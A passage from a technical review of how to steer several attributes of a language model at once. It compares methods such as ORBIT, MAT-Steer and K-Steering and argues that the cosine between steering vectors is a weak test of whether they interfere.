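An activation already at the desired level does not change, and the others change only enough to reach it. This is similar to Wang and colleagues' concept algebra, which replaces one component of the noise prediction.

ORBIT preserves the activation's length. It finds a small subspace that contains all the requested attributes, rotates the activation's component in that subspace towards them, and leaves the rest unchanged. But an activation can still move far without changing length. Reversing its direction, for example, moves it by twice its length.

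Rotation alone kept the text coherent but often steered it only weakly. Ghasemi and colleagues therefore added a push along the attributes' directions. A fixed push raised the scores but could make the text less coherent when they combined more attributes. A calibrated push gave the best balance between scores and coherence. ORBIT also acts in every layer and skips some tokens, so its advantage over summed vectors doesn't come from size control alone.

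### Sparse edits: untested

SEGA keeps only the largest entries of each edit, which often correspond to the part of the picture that should change. The entries of a residual stream don't correspond to locations. Setting most entries of each steering vector to zero would leave two vectors with fewer nonzero entries in common, but later layers mix the entries, so this might not separate the attributes.

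Language researchers have more often tried to limit which tokens they steer. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, introduced MAT-Steer, which learns a gate for each attribute. Its steering function is

f(a) = a + Σₜ Gₜ(a) θₜ

where a is one token's activation, θₜ is the vector for attribute t, and the gate Gₜ(a) lies between 0 and 1. In the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the gate for bias should open at "harmed" and stay nearly closed at "the". Training penalises open gates, so the method learns to leave most tokens almost unchanged.

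Nguyen and colleagues used MAT-Steer to steer truthfulness, toxicity and bias together in Llama 3.1 8B, and it did better on all three than fine-tuning and earlier steering methods. Besides using sparse gates, MAT-Steer trains its vectors together, pushes them towards being perpendicular and restores each activation's original length, so we can't tell from the overall result how much the gates helped.

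ORBIT has a simpler gate that needs no training. It measures how far each token's activation already points towards an attribute and steers only the tokens that point away from it. Here too, the gate is one of several changes from summed vectors, so its effect can't be isolated. A direct test would use the same vectors with and without gates, with strengths set so that each attribute changes by the same amount in both versions when steered alone. Comparing the two versions when several attributes are steered together would then show whether gates reduce interference.

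### Training for combinations: untested

Training CompSlider on random combinations of attributes greatly reduced attribute bleed in images. No language model experiment described here compares the same method trained on single attributes and on combinations. MAT-Steer comes closest because all its vectors can act during training, but it also differs from the methods it is compared with in other ways.

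*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) introduces K-Steering, which trains one small classifier to recognise all the attributes, either tones or debating styles, from a language model's activations. Each training example has only one label, so the classifier is not trained on combinations. To steer towards several labels at once, K-Steering moves the activation in the direction that most increases their average score in the classifier.

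They tested one, two and three labels on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, comparing K-Steering with the average of separate steering vectors. A second classifier measured how much more probable the requested labels became:

| Method, conversational tones | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vectors | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| K-Steering | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

K-Steering's gains, averaged over the three models, also shrink quickly as tones are added, but much of that decline comes from how they are measured. The classifier's probabilities sum to one, so two requested tones can average at most one half and three at most one third. With six tones, the average before steering is one sixth, so the largest possible gains are 0.83 for one requested tone, 0.33 for two and 0.17 for three. K-Steering achieved about 40, 47 and 46 percent of these, so it hardly weakened relative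 to the maximum. Averaged vectors achieved 19, 37 and 14 percent.

K-Steering did better on average, but not in every test. With Mistral 7B, averaged vectors scored 0.12 on pairs of tones, while K-Steering scored 0.09. Oozeer and colleagues also used a language model to judge the replies for the combinations on which the two methods differed most. With three labels, it rated averaged vectors higher in three of five comparisons.

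Ghasemi and colleagues found the opposite, even for single tones. On Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models Oozeer and colleagues used, summed vectors scored 5.75 out of 10 and K-Steering scored 4.59. Different judges and strength settings may explain the disagreement, but it leaves little evidence that a jointly trained classifier is better. ORBIT, which doesn't train a classifier, outperformed K-Steering in most of these tests. Ghasemi and colleagues also report that ORBIT beat MAT-Steer in separate comparisons. So joint training is not the only way to improve combinations, though it might still improve ORBIT.

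### Perpendicular directions: mostly contradicted

Kang and colleagues make the best case for combining perpendicular vectors. They combined vectors for language, conciseness and weaker refusals in four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The language and refusal vectors were almost perpendicular, and combining them worked better on average than asking for both properties in the prompt. The language and conciseness vectors overlapped slightly in late layers, and combining them generally worked worse than a prompt. They suggest that vectors may need to be nearly perpendicular to combine well.

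A simpler explanation is that prompting works better for some properties than for others. Models readily follow a prompt that asks for a short answer in German, so steering is hard-pressed to do better. Prompting is easier to beat on harmful requests, which models often refuse even when the prompt tells them to comply. Steering for all three properties together also beat prompting in every model, although it used the same language and conciseness vectors.

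Another reason the overlap doesn't explain the result is that it appeared in late layers, while Kang and colleagues added the language vector in an early layer and the conciseness vector in a middle one.

Ogasawara and colleagues tested perpendicular directions more directly, using pairs of traits in Llama 2 7B Chat with cosines from 0.03 to 0.87. Their method describes each activation in new coordinates, in which the traits' directions become perpendicular axes. If the original directions are the columns of a matrix U, the new coordinates are the amounts z of each direction needed to build the activation's component in their span:

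component of x in the span of U = Uz

The program changes z and converts the result back to an activation. Adding δ to coordinate j therefore adds δuⱼ to the activation, which is the same as ordinary steering along uⱼ. So the new coordinates make no difference to additive steering at equal strengths.

Yet Ogasawara and colleagues report such a difference when steering toward lower sycophancy and higher warmth together. The warmth score was 61.5 without steering, 30.0 with ordinary addition and 42.0 with addition in the new coordinates. By their own formulas, something other than the change of coordinates must explain the higher score, such as a difference in steering strength.

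The new coordinates do matter when the program sets levels. If it sets one trait after another, the result depends on the order, as in the earlier sketch of age and smile. In the new coordinates, the program can set both values together, so the order no longer matters.

Ogasawara and colleagues measured how much a trait's score varied when they changed the other trait's setting (its *sensitivity*), and how far its own setting could move the score (its *range*). For pairs with cosines of 0.62 or more, the averages were:

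| Method | Sensitivity | Range, other trait at −1 | Range, other trait at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding vectors | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.79 |
| Setting levels in turn | 0.98 if set first, 0.36 if set last | 3.22 | 3.04 |
| Setting levels in new coordinates | 0.83 | 3.22 | 3.51 |

Most of the improvement comes from setting levels instead of adding vectors. The new coordinates make the trait that would otherwise be set first less sensitive, but they make the other one more sensitive. Setting levels in turn gives an average sensitivity of 0.67 over both positions, which is lower than with the new coordinates. The new coordinates also scored slightly lower on bias, toxicity and truthfulness than setting levels without them.

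Separate coordinates prevent an order effect, but some interference remains because each direction still adds to the other attribute's level. In the earlier sketch, with age along (1, 0) and smile along (0.6, 0.8), setting both new coordinates to 1 gives the same point as adding the two directions, and both attributes have a level of 1.6 there.

Removing an overlap can still reduce a known side effect. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, removing the directions for particular words from the analogy vector cut unwanted uses of "imagine" by 92 percent in Gemma and 75 percent in Llama. But at the usual strengths of 0.5 to 1, the original and cleaned vectors worked about equally well.

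### Why the cosine is a doubtful test of independence

The cosine between two steering vectors depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. At its last layer, a language model represents the text so far as a vector λ(x) and each possible next token as a vector γ(y). The token's score is λ(x) · γ(y). *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a change of coordinates that leaves every prediction the same. For any invertible matrix A and constant vector γ₀, let

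g(y) = A(γ(y) − γ₀)

ℓ(x) = (A⁻¹)ᵀ λ(x)

The new score is

ℓ(x) · g(y) = λ(x) · γ(y) − λ(x) · γ₀

The last term is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. The model would still produce the same text as before the change, whether or not it is steered, but the angle between two steering vectors can be different. For example, one choice of A leaves (1, 0) unchanged and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1), which raises their cosine from 0 to 0.71.

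Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, chose the coordinates based on what the concepts mean. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. A word's language and the gender of the person it refers to are separable, since English and French both have words for men and words for women. Changing English to French and English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't be in both French and Russian.

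This is the language counterpart of causal separability in images. Wang and colleagues require two concepts to affect separate parts of an image, while Park and colleagues require only that every combination of the concepts' values makes sense. Veitch is an author of both papers.

The two theories also treat angles differently. In concept algebra, separable concepts have their own subspaces, which need not be perpendicular. Park and colleagues instead look for a *causal inner product*, a way of measuring angles that makes separable concepts perpendicular. They estimate it from the covariance matrix C of the token vectors γ(y). For two steering vectors u and v at the last layer, it is

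⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀCv

Adding u changes the score of token y by u · γ(y), and adding v changes it by v · γ(y). The causal inner product is the covariance of these two changes across the vocabulary. It is therefore zero when v, on the whole, makes the tokens that u makes more likely neither more nor less likely. Unlike the ordinary cosine, it doesn't depend on the choice of A.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that versions of the hypothesis differ in which representations they count as the same. The ordinary cosine is meaningful if representations count as the same only when they differ by a rotation, because rotations preserve angles, but not if they can differ by any invertible linear change.

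The causal inner product is also an incomplete test of independence. It describes the last layer, but developers usually add vectors in earlier layers, and the layers that follow transform the vectors' effects nonlinearly. It also averages over the whole vocabulary, so two vectors could have an inner product of zero and still conflict over a few important words.

Few language-model papers relate their theory to diffusion models. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) does so briefly, noting that related work on text-to-image models relied heavily on the score, unlike its own approach. That description fits Wang and colleagues' concept algebra.

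Ogasawara and colleagues' measurements show how little a small cosine can guarantee. When they added vectors, the sensitivity of the wealth-seeking score to the other trait was:

| Other trait | Cosine with wealth-seeking | Sensitivity of wealth-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Accepting correction | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Short-sightedness | 0.03 | 0.57 |

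The cosine fell almost to zero, but the sensitivity fell by only about a quarter. Some of the remaining effect may be general damage, because the researchers turned the other trait up and down to a strength of 2. Repeating the test at lower strengths would help to separate this damage from interference between the vectors. Changing one vector's strength and measuring the other attribute is therefore a better test of interference than calculating the angle between the vectors.
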